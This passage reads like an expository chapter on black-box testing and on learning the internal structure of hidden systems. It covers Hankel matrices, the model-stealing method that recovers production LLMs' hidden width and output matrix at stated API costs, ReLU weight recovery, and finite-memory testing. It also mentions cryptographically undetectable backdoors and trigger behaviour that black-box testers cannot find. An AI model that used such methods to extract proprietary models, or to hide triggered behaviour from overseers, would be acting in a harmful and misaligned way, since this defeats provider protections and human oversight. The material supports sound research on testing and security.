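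It is better to test each condition separately when the tester can list the conditions that matter but can't predict how often each will occur in use. Suppose there are ten types of weather, and the car passes 5,299 random tests in each. Then, with 95% confidence, its fault rate is at most 0.1% in every type, and so in any mixture of them, including snow alone. This takes 52,990 tests instead of 2,996, and it works only if the tests for each type of weather resemble how people will drive in it.

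Targeted queries suit a tester who has reason to suspect particular inputs, perhaps because they lie on a boundary in the specification, caused a fault in a similar product or trigger a transition that no test has covered. A k-complete suite is a systematic form of targeting. One failure proves a fault, so the tester doesn't need to know how common the suspect inputs are. But if all the targeted tests pass, the clean-run formula doesn't apply, because the tester didn't draw them at random from the inputs in use.

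Adaptive queries are useful when the answer to one query helps the tester choose the next. A lock that clicks after each correct digit provides this help, as does a language model that gives harmful answers more often as the wording changes. Adaptive queries do no better than a fixed list against a silent lock. A tester who sees no change in the outputs after many adaptive queries should consider going back to targeted or random ones.

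A tester with 10,000 queries might use 7,000 for targeted and adaptive searches and keep the last 3,000 for a random sample. The sample comes last because engineers may repair the faults that the searches find, and the clean-run bound applies only to the version sampled. If the sample reveals a fault and they repair that too, the tester needs another 3,000 random queries.

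## Reading internal structure from numerical outputs

Most of the tests so far only check whether two outputs are the same. When outputs are numbers, their sizes can reveal more. Suppose a panel has ten switches, and a reset returns them to a fixed setting that the tester can't see. Each input flips one switch, so the panel has 1,024 states. If a display shows how many switches are on, the tester can find the whole setting in ten inputs by flipping each switch once and watching whether the number rises or falls. If the panel has only a lamp that lights when every switch is off, the tester has to try one setting after another, which may take more than a thousand inputs.

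### The Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix makes this difference measurable. It has a row for every history u and a column for every continuation v, and each entry is f(uv), the output after the system has received u and then v. If the output depends only on the current state, like the panel's display, two histories have the same row exactly when every continuation leads to the same output after both. The number of distinct rows is then the number of states in the smallest deterministic machine that produces these outputs.

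The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. The rank matters for linear machines, also called weighted automata. A linear machine stores its state as a list of k numbers. Each input multiplies the list by its own fixed k × k matrix, and the output is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the list. Every deterministic machine with numerical outputs can be written this way, with a 1 for the current state and a 0 for every other state.

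In a linear machine, f(uv) combines the k numbers that u leaves in the list with k numbers that depend only on v. Every row is therefore a combination of the same k rows, so the rank is at most k. Fliess's 1974 theorem gives the converse. *Feasability of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (2023) states that if the rank is finite, it equals the number of states, here meaning the length of the list, in the smallest linear machine that computes f.

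Both versions of the panel have 1,024 distinct rows. With the display, the rank is 11, because a linear machine can keep one number for each switch and a constant 1. Flipping a switch replaces its number s with 1 − s, and the display shows the sum of the switches' numbers. With the lamp, the rank is 1,024, because each setting needs a different combination of flips to light the lamp. The richer output lets the tester describe the same switches with a much smaller model.

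### A turnstile that displays its coin count

Suppose a turnstile has a display showing how many coins it has taken since the reset, and pushes don't change the number. Part of its Hankel matrix looks like this:

| History | No further input | One more coin | Two more coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cc | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each number of coins gives a different row, so no finite-state machine behaves like this. But the row for n coins is always n times the second row minus (n − 1) times the first. The first two rows are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2.

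The tester can build a linear machine from these numbers. Its state is a pair (x, y), where x is the number now on the display and y is the number it would show after one more coin. The pair starts at (0, 1). A push does not change it, and a coin changes it to (y, 2y − x), so three coins correctly give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4). The tester can get every number needed from three output queries, ccc, pc and cpc. *Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) gives the general method, which factors a finite block of the matrix and then solves one linear equation for each input.

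The real device may store something else, such as the coin count and a constant 1. The tester can convert that pair into (x, y) and back, so the outputs don't show which pair the device uses. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) notes that the smallest linear machine is unique only up to an invertible change of coordinates, such as this one. In the smallest deterministic machine, only the names of the states can vary.

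### A finite block gives only a lower bound

The model with two numbers is correct only if the full matrix has rank 2. Suppose the display has three digits and returns to 0 after 999. If no query contains more than 999 coins, every block of the matrix the tester can fill in has rank at most 2, even though the full matrix has rank 1,000.

A finite block can't have a higher rank than the whole matrix, so its rank gives a minimum size for the system, as a set of pairwise apart nodes does. *Efficient Planning under Partial Observability with Unnormalized Q Functions and Spectral Learning* (2019) calls a block complete if it has the same rank as the whole matrix, and only a complete block is sure to yield the right machine. The tester can't tell from the numbers in a block whether it is complete. A tester who knows that the matrix has rank at most n can get a complete block by using all histories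 and continuations with fewer than n inputs, but their number grows exponentially with n if there are two or more possible inputs.

Numerical outputs don't help the tester if they never change. For example, a combination lock that outputs 1 when it opens and 0 otherwise gives the tester a block of zeros, which has rank 0, until a query contains the code.

Small errors cause the opposite problem, because they usually make every row look independent. The tester then calculates the block's singular values, which measure how much of the block lies in each of a set of independent directions. An exact matrix has as many non-zero singular values as its rank. With rounding errors or noise, the tester looks for a sharp drop from large values to tiny ones. According to *Dimension-free Concentration Bounds on Hankel Matrices for Spectral Learning* (2013), a larger block estimated from random samples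 needn't be much less accurate overall, so the main reason to leave data out is a shortage of computing power.

### The hidden width of a language model

Before a language model produces the next token (a word or a piece of a word), it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector, by a fixed matrix. The length of the hidden vector is the model's hidden width. One version of LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096.

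Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this bottleneck to measure the width from outside. If h is the width, every list of scores is a combination of the same h lists, so a matrix of score lists has rank at most h, however many prompts the tester tries. The rank equals h if the hidden vectors and the fixed matrix both use all h dimensions. It normally grows with each new prompt until the tester has tried h prompts, then stops growing. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, it stopped at 2,048, the model's true width.

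The estimates were within one of the true width on five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was estimated at 757. At the model's usual numerical precision, its hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions. The other eleven, which were much weaker, appeared when the researchers ran the model at higher precision. The method had found the smallest width that explains the outputs, which is all a black-box test can be expected to find.

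With OpenAI's permission, they also tested five commercial models available in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked them not to publish two. The table also gives the cost of recovering the fixed matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
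| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. The table therefore shows what was possible in early 2024.

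*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) finds that, under certain statistical assumptions, enough complete rankings of the tokens from most to least likely reveal the width even without scores. For a small Pythia model, showing only the top part of each ranking could hide the fixed matrix while still letting a user recognise which model produced the ranking.

### What a width leaves open

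A tester can't tell from the width what a model computes. A developer can retrain a model to refuse requests that it used to answer, or to misbehave on a trigger, without changing its width, and the tester would find the same rank before and after. Carlini and colleagues note that width often correlates with the total number of parameters, so it is a clue to a model's size. They saw no obvious way to extend their method to the layers before the last one.

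Width isn't a reliable measure of ability either. The largest model in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) had a width of 2,560, but the best possible table of scores with that rank matched the word frequencies in a sample of text far more closely than the trained model did. Something other than width therefore limited the model's fit to that sample, though the same may not be true of much larger samples.

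A model may also use fewer independent quantities than its width suggests. A linear description of the points (t, t<sup>2</sup>, t<sup>3</sup>) needs three dimensions, but the single number t determines each point. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the same can happen in a language model when an earlier layer passes its information through a narrow non-linear step. The rank then overstates the number of independent quantities.

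A provider can even fake a larger width. Carlini and colleagues added weak random components to the hidden vector of GPT-2 Small, which made its width appear to be 1,024. The lower bound still holds for the whole service, which includes those components, but not for the model inside it.

### From the next token to whole continuations

The hidden vector determines the scores for the next token, but it needn't contain everything that will affect later tokens, so it is not the model's state in the sense used for machines. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a transformer, the usual type of language model, uses all the previous tokens each time instead of carrying one hidden state forward. To measure the state, a tester needs columns for longer continuations, as in a Hankel matrix.

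Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built such a matrix in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Each row corresponds to a history, and each column to a continuation paired with a possible next token. The entry is that token's score after the history and continuation, minus the average score of all tokens at that point. The model has logit rank d if no choice of histories and continuations gives a matrix with rank above d.

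A small hidden width doesn't imply a small logit rank. For example, a model with two tokens and a hidden width of 1 could set its one hidden number to 1 if the text so far consists of ten tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and to 0 otherwise. The next-token scores have rank 1. But each of the 1,024 possible ten-token histories has a different continuation that completes the copy. The matrix for these histories and continuations has rank 1,024, because detecting a copy requires information about all ten tokens.

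Golowich and colleagues proved a counterpart of Fliess's theorem for texts of a fixed maximum length. A language model has logit rank at most d exactly when a simple machine with d numbers in its state can generate texts with the same probabilities. After each token, this machine multiplies its state by a matrix that may depend on the token and its position, and it uses another matrix to turn the state into scores for the next token.

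### How low the rank is in practice

They then measured five trained models with between one and seven billion parameters. For their main measurements, they took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. None of the matrices was exactly low-rank, but their singular values shrank steadily. In OLMo-7b, the i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i<sup>−0.536</sup>.

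The error of the best rank-r approximation depends on the sum of the squares of the singular values after the r-th. If the singular values decay with an exponent above 0.5, this sum stays bounded as the matrix grows, so a fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative error. If the exponent is below 0.5, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. Most of the trained models had exponents slightly above 0.5, whereas an untrained OLMo-1b had one of about 0.37, so the low-rank structure comes from training and not just from the design of the network.

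But an exponent of 0.536 is only just high enough. In a very large matrix, the relative error would shrink in proportion to r<sup>−0.036</sup>, so halving it would require multiplying the rank by more than 200 million. Golowich and colleagues also report that the fitted exponent tended to fall slightly as the matrices grew, and a small drop could make it too low. However, they also measured how much an approximation changed the predicted probabilities, and that error fell steadily as the rank increased at every matrix size they tried, which supports their conclusion.

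The approximation is good enough to produce text. Researchers expressed each of 50 histories as a weighted combination of other histories, then chose each next token by combining those histories' scores with the same weights. The results were closer to the model's own predictions than when the weights were calculated from next-token scores alone. The relationships between histories also largely held when the researchers shuffled the tokens of the continuations into nonsense, so a tester may be able to compare histories without finding natural continuations for each.

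### Learning a low-rank model from queries

If a model has logit rank at most d exactly, not just approximately, a tester can learn it from queries that return next-token scores. Golowich and colleagues prove that the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required accuracy. Reading texts the model has produced is not enough in general, because even a model with logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity, a problem that researchers widely believe no efficient method can solve from random samples. Like L*, this method relies on choosing the queries, but it needs no counterexamples from a teacher.

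Real models have only approximately low rank. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) therefore allow an average error ε in the matrix entries, taken over histories and continuations that come mostly from the model's own text. They prove that an efficient method still produces a good copy if ε shrinks like 1/d<sup>C</sup>, where d is the rank and C is a sufficiently large constant.

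The measured models don't meet that condition. For OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and 4,000 continuations, the error shrank roughly like 1/d<sup>0.1</sup>, where d is the rank. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 would reduce the error by only about 37%, and halving it would require about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the method learned a rank-4,000 model that writes short, mostly readable children's stories, but the system it copied was a very small model trained on such stories. The theorem therefore shows that a tester could learn an idealised language model efficiently, but doesn't yet guarantee this for a real one.

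A small average error would also provide little evidence about whether the system has a rare trigger, just as a dummy can pass Angluin's random tests as a model of a combination lock.

### Recovering the weights themselves

With some neural networks, a tester can recover nearly all the internal numbers. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) studies networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

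Suppose a network has one input x and one unit, and its output is 3 · max(0, 2x − 4). Its graph is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. A tester can find the 2 and the 6 by trying different inputs, but 6 · max(0, x − 2) has the same graph. In any ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged, as does reordering the units in a layer along with their weights. At best, therefore, a tester can recover the weights up to reordering and rescaling.

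When there are several inputs, a unit in the first layer switches on along a flat boundary, and the position of that boundary gives its incoming weights up to scale. The boundary of a unit in a later layer bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit, and the bend reveals the weight connecting the two. Rolnick and Körding prove that the boundaries determine the number of units in each layer and all the weights of the hidden layers, up to reordering and rescaling, if three conditions hold:

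- The network's formula changes at every boundary, so no boundary is invisible in the outputs.
- The boundaries of any two connected units cross.
- The network isn't one of a set of exceptions so thin that randomly chosen weights would almost never fall into it.

The first condition is hard to check even with the weights. *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) reports that no simple method was known. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. According to Carlini and colleagues, such methods don't carry over to commercial language models because these models are far larger, take tokens instead of continuously adjustable numbers, and contain components that the methods can't handle.

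### When even the smallest network isn't unique

Some networks have internal details, beyond the order and scale of their units, that their outputs don't reveal. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) points out that if all the weights leaving a unit are zero, its incoming weights can have any value. The unit, like the turnstile's hidden coin counter, doesn't affect the output. Removing such surplus parts from a finite-state machine leaves a unique smallest machine, and one might expect the same of networks.

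Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, construct networks from which no unit can be removed, but whose weights can still change continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without affecting any output. Even a tester who knew such a network's output for every possible input, and knew that it had no surplus units, couldn't work out its weights.

Their main theorem, however, shows that for every arrangement of layers with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, there is a region of weights that the outputs determine up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units. For example, a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and one output has 661 weights and constants. Each of its 40 hidden units has a free scale, so the outputs can depend on at most 621 independent quantities, and the theorem shows that for some weights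 they depend on all 621. It doesn't show that a particular trained network's weights lie in such a region.

There is no agreed account of all the ways two deep ReLU networks can have the same outputs. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) claims to give one, including changes that involve three or more layers at once. A few months later, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) described the general problem for networks with more than one hidden layer as still unsolved, to its authors' knowledge.

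These ambiguities don't affect predictions of the outputs, which are the same for all the possible networks, but they do limit claims about individual parts. For instance, one unit may have larger incoming weights than another in the network being tested, but not in a rescaled copy that no black-box test could distinguish from it.

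## Testing with less memory or computing power than the system

An observation tree, a test suite and a Hankel matrix all take up memory, and drawing conclusions from them takes computing time. A tester who is short of either can miss something that a better-equipped tester would find in the same outputs.

The theory of testing with limited memory is older than the theory of testing with limited computing power. An observer with unlimited memory can identify which of two random sources is producing a stream of data, with as small a chance of error as they like, by watching for long enough. Hellman and Cover proved that if the observer has only S memory states, the chance of error stays above some fixed positive level however long they watch.

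### An error that more watching doesn't reduce

Suppose the source is a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. After each flip, the observer moves to a new state by a fixed rule, which may use random numbers. Each state has an answer attached to it, "fair" or "biased". Whatever the rule, the long-run error with at least one of the two coins is no lower than

1 / (1 + √(g<sup>S−1</sup>))

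The number g is the strongest evidence that a single observation can give in one direction, multiplied by the strongest it can give in the other. Heads is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one, and tails is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as likely with the fair coin as with the biased one, so g = 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

| Memory states | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 45.0% |
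| 5 | 30.8% |
| 9 | 16.5% |
| 16 | 4.6% |
| 23 | 1.1% |
| 24 | 0.9% |

An observer with plenty of memory can reduce its error rate to about 1% by counting the heads in roughly 540 flips, while an observer with nine states will still be wrong at least 16.5% of the time after a billion flips.

The proof compares how much time the observer spends in each state with the two coins. For each state, the share of time spent there with the biased coin is divided by the share with the fair coin, and the states are lined up from the lowest ratio to the highest. Wherever this line is cut, the observer crosses the cut upwards as often as downwards in the long run, with either coin. Swapping the fair coin for the biased one multiplies the probability of heads by 1.2 and that of tails by 0.8, so an upward move becomes at most 1.2 times as likely and a downward move at least 0.8 times as likely. The crossings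 can stay in balance only if the ratio just above the cut is at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 times the ratio just below it. There are S−1 places to cut the line, so the highest ratio is at most 1.5<sup>S−1</sup> times the lowest.

An observer who is right 99% of the time with both coins needs states with widely different ratios. The observer spends at least 99% of the time in "biased" states with the biased coin and at most 1% with the fair coin, so at least one of those states has a ratio of at least 99. By the same argument, at least one "fair" state has a ratio of at most 1/99. The highest ratio is then at least 99 × 99 = 9,801 times the lowest. Since 1.5<sup>22</sup> is about 7,480 and 1.5<sup>23</sup> is about 11,220, the observer needs at least 24 states.

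### The saturating counter

Hellman and Cover also found a rule that can get arbitrarily close to the lower bound. Its states are numbered from 1 to S. The observer moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, but stays in place after heads in state S or tails in state 1.

A plain counter of this kind with nine states is wrong at least a third of the time with one of the coins, wherever the tester draws the line between "fair" and "biased", because a fair coin makes it spend equal time in all nine. Hellman and Cover improved it by making the end states hard to leave. When a tail comes up in the top state, or a head in the bottom state, the rule uses a random number to move the observer with only a small probability. The observer then spends nearly all the time at one end or the other, where the evidence is strongest.

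For these two coins and nine states, the probability of leaving should be 1.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 5.06 times as high at the "biased" end as at the "fair" end. Whether the coin is fair or biased, the observer then spends 5.06 times as long at the end that matches the coin as at the other end, so the error is 1/6.06, or 16.5%.

Making the ends harder to leave brings the counter's error closer to the floor but never all the way, because an observer who could never leave an end would be stuck at whichever one they reached first. It also slows the test. If a head moves the observer off the "fair" end only once in a thousand times, an observer who starts there with a biased coin needs about 4,800 flips on average to get to the correct end.

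Using random numbers can save a tester a lot of memory. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, showed that for any number of states, there are problems in which every deterministic rule with that many states is wrong almost half the time, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. But for any one problem, Hellman (1972) proved in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that some fixed number of extra bits is enough for a deterministic rule to beat the best random one, however large the memory. For the two coins here, Berg and colleagues describe a deterministic rule that waits for long runs of heads or tails. By their formula, it needs about twice as many states as the random rule when the memory is large, which is one extra bit.

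The floor above gives the two coins equal weight. Suppose instead the tester knows that 99 coins in 100 are fair. A state then justifies the answer "biased" only if its ratio is above 99. With twelve states or fewer, the highest ratio is at most 1.5<sup>11</sup> ≈ 86 times the lowest, and the lowest can't be above 1. No state reaches 99, so the tester does best by ignoring the coin and always answering "fair", which is wrong 1% of the time. With 24 states, Hellman and Cover's general formula gives an error of about 0.18%.

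All these memories are tiny. Twenty-four states fit in five bits, and a byte, with 256 states, would lower the error floor for these coins to less than one in 10<sup>22</sup>. For an error of 1%, even telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.1% of the time takes only 2,299 states, which fit in twelve bits. The floor almost never limits how well a tester with an ordinary computer can tell two known sources apart.

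### Using a clock as memory

Hellman and Cover's lower bound on error holds only if the tester uses the same rule at every step. Thomas Cover showed in 1969 that if the rule can change over time, four states are enough to tell the two coins apart with an error that shrinks to zero. Koplowitz (1975), in *Necessary and sufficient memory size for m-hypothesis testing*, reduced the number to three and proved that two are too few.

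Cover's four states are two bits. One holds the current answer, and the other records whether the current block of flips has gone entirely one way so far. The blocks alternate:

- In a heads block, the observer changes the answer to "biased" if every flip is heads.
- In a tails block, the observer changes the answer to "fair" if every flip is tails.
- In any other case, the answer stays as it was.

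The blocks slowly get longer. If the tester sets the dividing line at 55% heads, the thousandth heads block is about twelve flips long. A biased coin gives twelve heads in a row about once in 460 tries, and a fair coin once in 4,096. The lengths grow slowly enough that a biased coin will keep completing heads blocks forever, but fast enough that a fair coin will complete only a finite number. The same holds for tails blocks with the coins reversed. With probability one, the tester therefore makes only a finite number of mistakes.

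But something has to mark where each block ends. Cover pointed out that the tester's memory is finite only if the step number comes from outside. A clock that counts a million flips needs a million states, or about twenty bits, so the tester has moved the memory into the clock. Berg and colleagues leave rules that use a clock out of most of their survey for this reason, and because not counting the clock's memory leads to results they call absurd.

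*A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (Hirschler and Cover, 1975) describes a test of whether a coin's probability of heads is rational, using only eight memory states and a clock. With probability one, the observer makes only finitely many mistakes, except when the probability of heads falls in a certain set of irrational values whose total length is zero. But the observer never learns whether the last mistake has already happened. No finite record of flips can settle the question, because every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The guarantee is therefore of little use to a tester who has to sign a report by a certain date.

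Most systems also have states, so their outputs, unlike coin flips, aren't independent. *Finite memory hypothesis testing with dependent samples* (Koplowitz, 1979) extended the three-state result to a class of sources with dependent outputs, including Markov processes, in which the next output depends only on the present state.

### Sources that adapt to the tester

*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) replaces the coin, which doesn't react to the observer, with an adversary who does. The adversary sees every past output and every state the observer has been in, and uses this information to choose the distribution of the next output. The adversary must stay within one of two sets of distributions, and the observer has to work out which one.

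Suppose the adversary keeps the probability of heads either between 40% and 50% or between 60% and 70%. Being able to adapt doesn't help the adversary. The hardest case is a coin whose probability of heads stays at 50% or 60%, where the two ranges are closest, and the same saturating counter does at least as well against every other strategy. With nine states, the error rate again can't go below 16.5%.

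When a system has more than two possible outputs, the best evidence may come from a weighted combination of outputs rather than a single one. Managoli and Prabhakaran give an example with three outputs, a, b and c. Under one hypothesis, all three are equally likely. Under the other, an adversary can choose any probabilities, as long as the probability of a plus twice the probability of b equals one half. The output b then appears at most a quarter of the time, so it always favours the first hypothesis, but a can appear anywhere from never to half the time. An observer who moves up on b, moves down on c and ignores a does only as well as if g were 3. The best rule raises g to 4 by counting a as weaker evidence than b. The observer moves up on b, up with probability one third on a, and down on c. Under the second hypothesis, a downward move is then exactly three times as likely as an upward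 one whatever probabilities the adversary chooses, so the adversary gains nothing by switching between strategies.

In general, g becomes the smallest value that Hellman and Cover's formula gives for any pair of distributions, one from each set. The lower bound on the error has the same form as before, and there is always a rule with one extra state whose error is no higher than that bound. The theorem assumes that the tester knows both sets. If the sets share a distribution, the adversary can use it, so g = 1 and the lower bound is 50% for every amount of memory. The same is true if a bad system can behave exactly like a good one for as long as the test lasts.

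### A task that needs a lot of memory

Some tasks need a large memory. Suppose a panel has d switches, an unknown set of which are live, and a lamp that is on when an odd number of live switches are up. An observer sees a series of random switch settings, each with whether the lamp is on, and tries to work out which switches are live.

Each observation shows whether the number of live switches among those that are up is odd or even, which gives one equation. Slightly more than d random equations are usually enough to determine which switches are live, and a computer can solve them quickly by elimination, as in school algebra. Storing them takes about d<sup>2</sup> bits. An observer with less memory can wait for settings with exactly one switch up, each of which shows directly whether that switch is live. This takes little more than d bits, but with 40 switches only about one random setting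 in 27 billion has exactly one switch up.

Ran Raz proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) that there is little middle ground between needing a lot of memory and needing a huge number of observations. As Berg and colleagues state the theorem, any observer with less than d<sup>2</sup>/25 bits of memory needs at least 2<sup>d/25</sup> observations, where d is the number of switches. For 1,000 switches, an observer with a million bits (about 125 kilobytes) needs about a thousand observations, while one with less than 40,000 bits needs at least a trillion. At a thousand observations a second, the first observer would finish in about a second and the other would need about 35 years or more.

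*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) notes that the bound also holds for an observer who only wants to learn the rule approximately, and Berg and colleagues report that Raz later proved similar bounds for a large class of learning problems. However, the constants in the theorem are weak. For 100 switches, it only guarantees that an observer with less than 400 bits of memory needs at least 16 observations, and nobody could solve the problem with so few anyway.

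Raz's observer can't set the switches. A tester who can needs only d queries, with one switch up in each, and d bits to record the results. Choosing the inputs removes the need for a large memory in this task, but not in every task. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) studies a search for a point that satisfies hidden constraints. The searcher chooses the queries, but a shortage of memory can still increase the number of queries exponentially.

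### Finding the smallest machine that fits the data

A tester may be able to store all the data but lack the time to work out what it implies. Suppose a log contains some input sequences and a yes-or-no output for each, and the tester wants the smallest finite-state machine that fits. The tester can easily check whether a proposed machine fits by running it on the log, but finding the smallest one is hard. With ten states and two inputs, there are about 10<sup>23</sup> ways to fill in the table of transitions and outputs.

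E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that the problem is NP-hard. A method guaranteed to solve it in polynomial time would therefore also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as optimal scheduling, for which nobody has found one.

The difficulty comes from the nodes of the observation tree that aren't apart. To build a small machine, the tester has to decide which of these nodes to merge into one state, and every merger forces others further down the tree. Two mergers may each fit the log but be incompatible with each other. If the log had no gaps, like the complete set of sequences in the earlier turnstile example, the outputs would determine which nodes to merge.

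Accepting a somewhat larger machine doesn't help in the worst case. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to keep the number of states within any fixed power of the smallest possible number, whether that is the square, the cube or the hundredth power.

Still, Gold's theorem and Pitt and Warmuth's are about finding a machine of a particular kind. A tester who only wants to predict the system's outputs could use any sort of model, perhaps a neural network, and it needn't be the smallest. So the theorems don't show that prediction is hard.

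### Prediction and code-breaking

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant largely ruled out that possibility in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989). Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it.

Imagine a machine that contains the private key. Its input is an encrypted message, and its output is the last bit of the original. Now suppose that some program could learn to predict this machine from random examples:

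1. An eavesdropper who has only the public key makes up random messages and encrypts them.
2. The eavesdropper knows the last bit of each, having written the messages, and so has as many correct examples as the program needs.
3. The program learns from these examples to predict the machine's output.
4. The eavesdropper gives the program someone else's encrypted message and reads off the last bit.

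For standard encryption systems such as RSA, predicting the last bit of a message from its encrypted form even slightly better than chance would break the encryption. Kearns and Valiant showed that a finite-state machine of moderate size can recover this bit if each input is written out in a suitably expanded form. So if these systems are secure, no polynomial-time method can learn to predict every finite-state machine from random examples, whatever kind of model the method uses.

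The theorem rests on an assumption that much commerce relies on but nobody has proved. The theorem is also about worst-case machines, and most machines are very different. Freund, Kearns and colleagues showed that a tester can learn a typical machine from a single random walk. But the machine in the argument is less contrived than a combination lock that fills a table, because real systems routinely decrypt messages.

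### Why efficient query learning is still possible

The hardness applies to a tester who can only watch the machine. L* and L# can learn any finite-state machine, including the one with the private key, with a moderate number of queries. Both need answers to output queries, which an eavesdropper who has only the public key can't supply. A tester who has the machine can run those queries and, with random examples in place of the teacher, can efficiently learn to predict the machine.

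But choosing queries doesn't always help. Some encryption stays secure even if an attacker can have any other message decrypted on request, and a tester learns nothing useful by choosing queries to a system built around it. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved, again assuming that certain encryption problems are hard, that there are several kinds of compactly described system for which no polynomial-time method can learn to predict every example, even if it chooses its own queries. One kind is a combination of many small finite-state machines that answers "yes" only when all of them do.

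A combination of finite-state machines is itself a finite-state machine, so L* can learn it. This is consistent with Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem because the two results use different measures of the system's size. For example, a device might have ten counters that repeat every 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 steps, and a lamp that lights when all ten are at zero. The counters have 129 states between them, but the smallest single machine with the same behaviour has 6,469,693,230, because the lamp lights only once in that many steps. L* is efficient relative to the larger number. Anyone who guesses how this particular device works can understand it easily, but the theorem implies that no method can learn all combinations of this kind efficiently relative to the smaller number.

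Nearly every real system has a compact description, such as a few hundred lines of code, but a vast number of states. A guarantee that the number of queries grows only with the square of the number of states is therefore of little use, and the tester needs a method that works with the compact description instead. If the system contains strong encryption, such a method may not exist.

A developer can use the same gap in computing power to hide a model's behaviour from testers. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can give it hidden behaviour that no tester with realistic computing power can detect by querying it. Srivastava's theorem about triggers that only a key-holder can produce depends on a similar assumption.

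### Checking answers one at a time

All the results so far concern a tester who has to find out everything alone. If the system has to justify its answers, a much weaker tester can often check them.

Checking the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers, can take much less computation than multiplying them in the usual way. Suppose a system returns C as the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. In a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, the tester picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. That takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ for at least half of all possible lists. Twenty checks, each with a new random list, therefore miss an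 error less than once in a million times and take about 60 million multiplications.

The check does not depend on how many states the system has. A wrong product would fail it even if the system had a billion states or a trigger that caused errors only on certain inputs. Passing the check does not show that the next product will be correct, so each product needs its own check.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this into a general theory of program checking in the late 1980s. Their checkers may also run the program on other inputs and compare the answers. Blum and Kannan assume that the program gives a fixed answer to each input, whatever the tester asked before. If the system remembers earlier queries, the tester must be able to reset it reliably before each new one. Freivalds's check makes a weaker assumption, that the system commits to C before it can see r. Both methods need an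 exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for a matrix product but not, for example, for good medical advice.

### Interactive proofs

Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, do not assume that the system's answers are fixed. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power, may remember everything, and may lie.

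In a well-known example by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, a prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. This can be hard to decide for large networks. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different names, the shuffled copy carries no information about which one was picked, so the prover can only guess, and would get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million times. Provided that the prover can't see the secret choices, twenty correct answers let the verifier be confident that the networks differ, without having a practical way to work it out alone.

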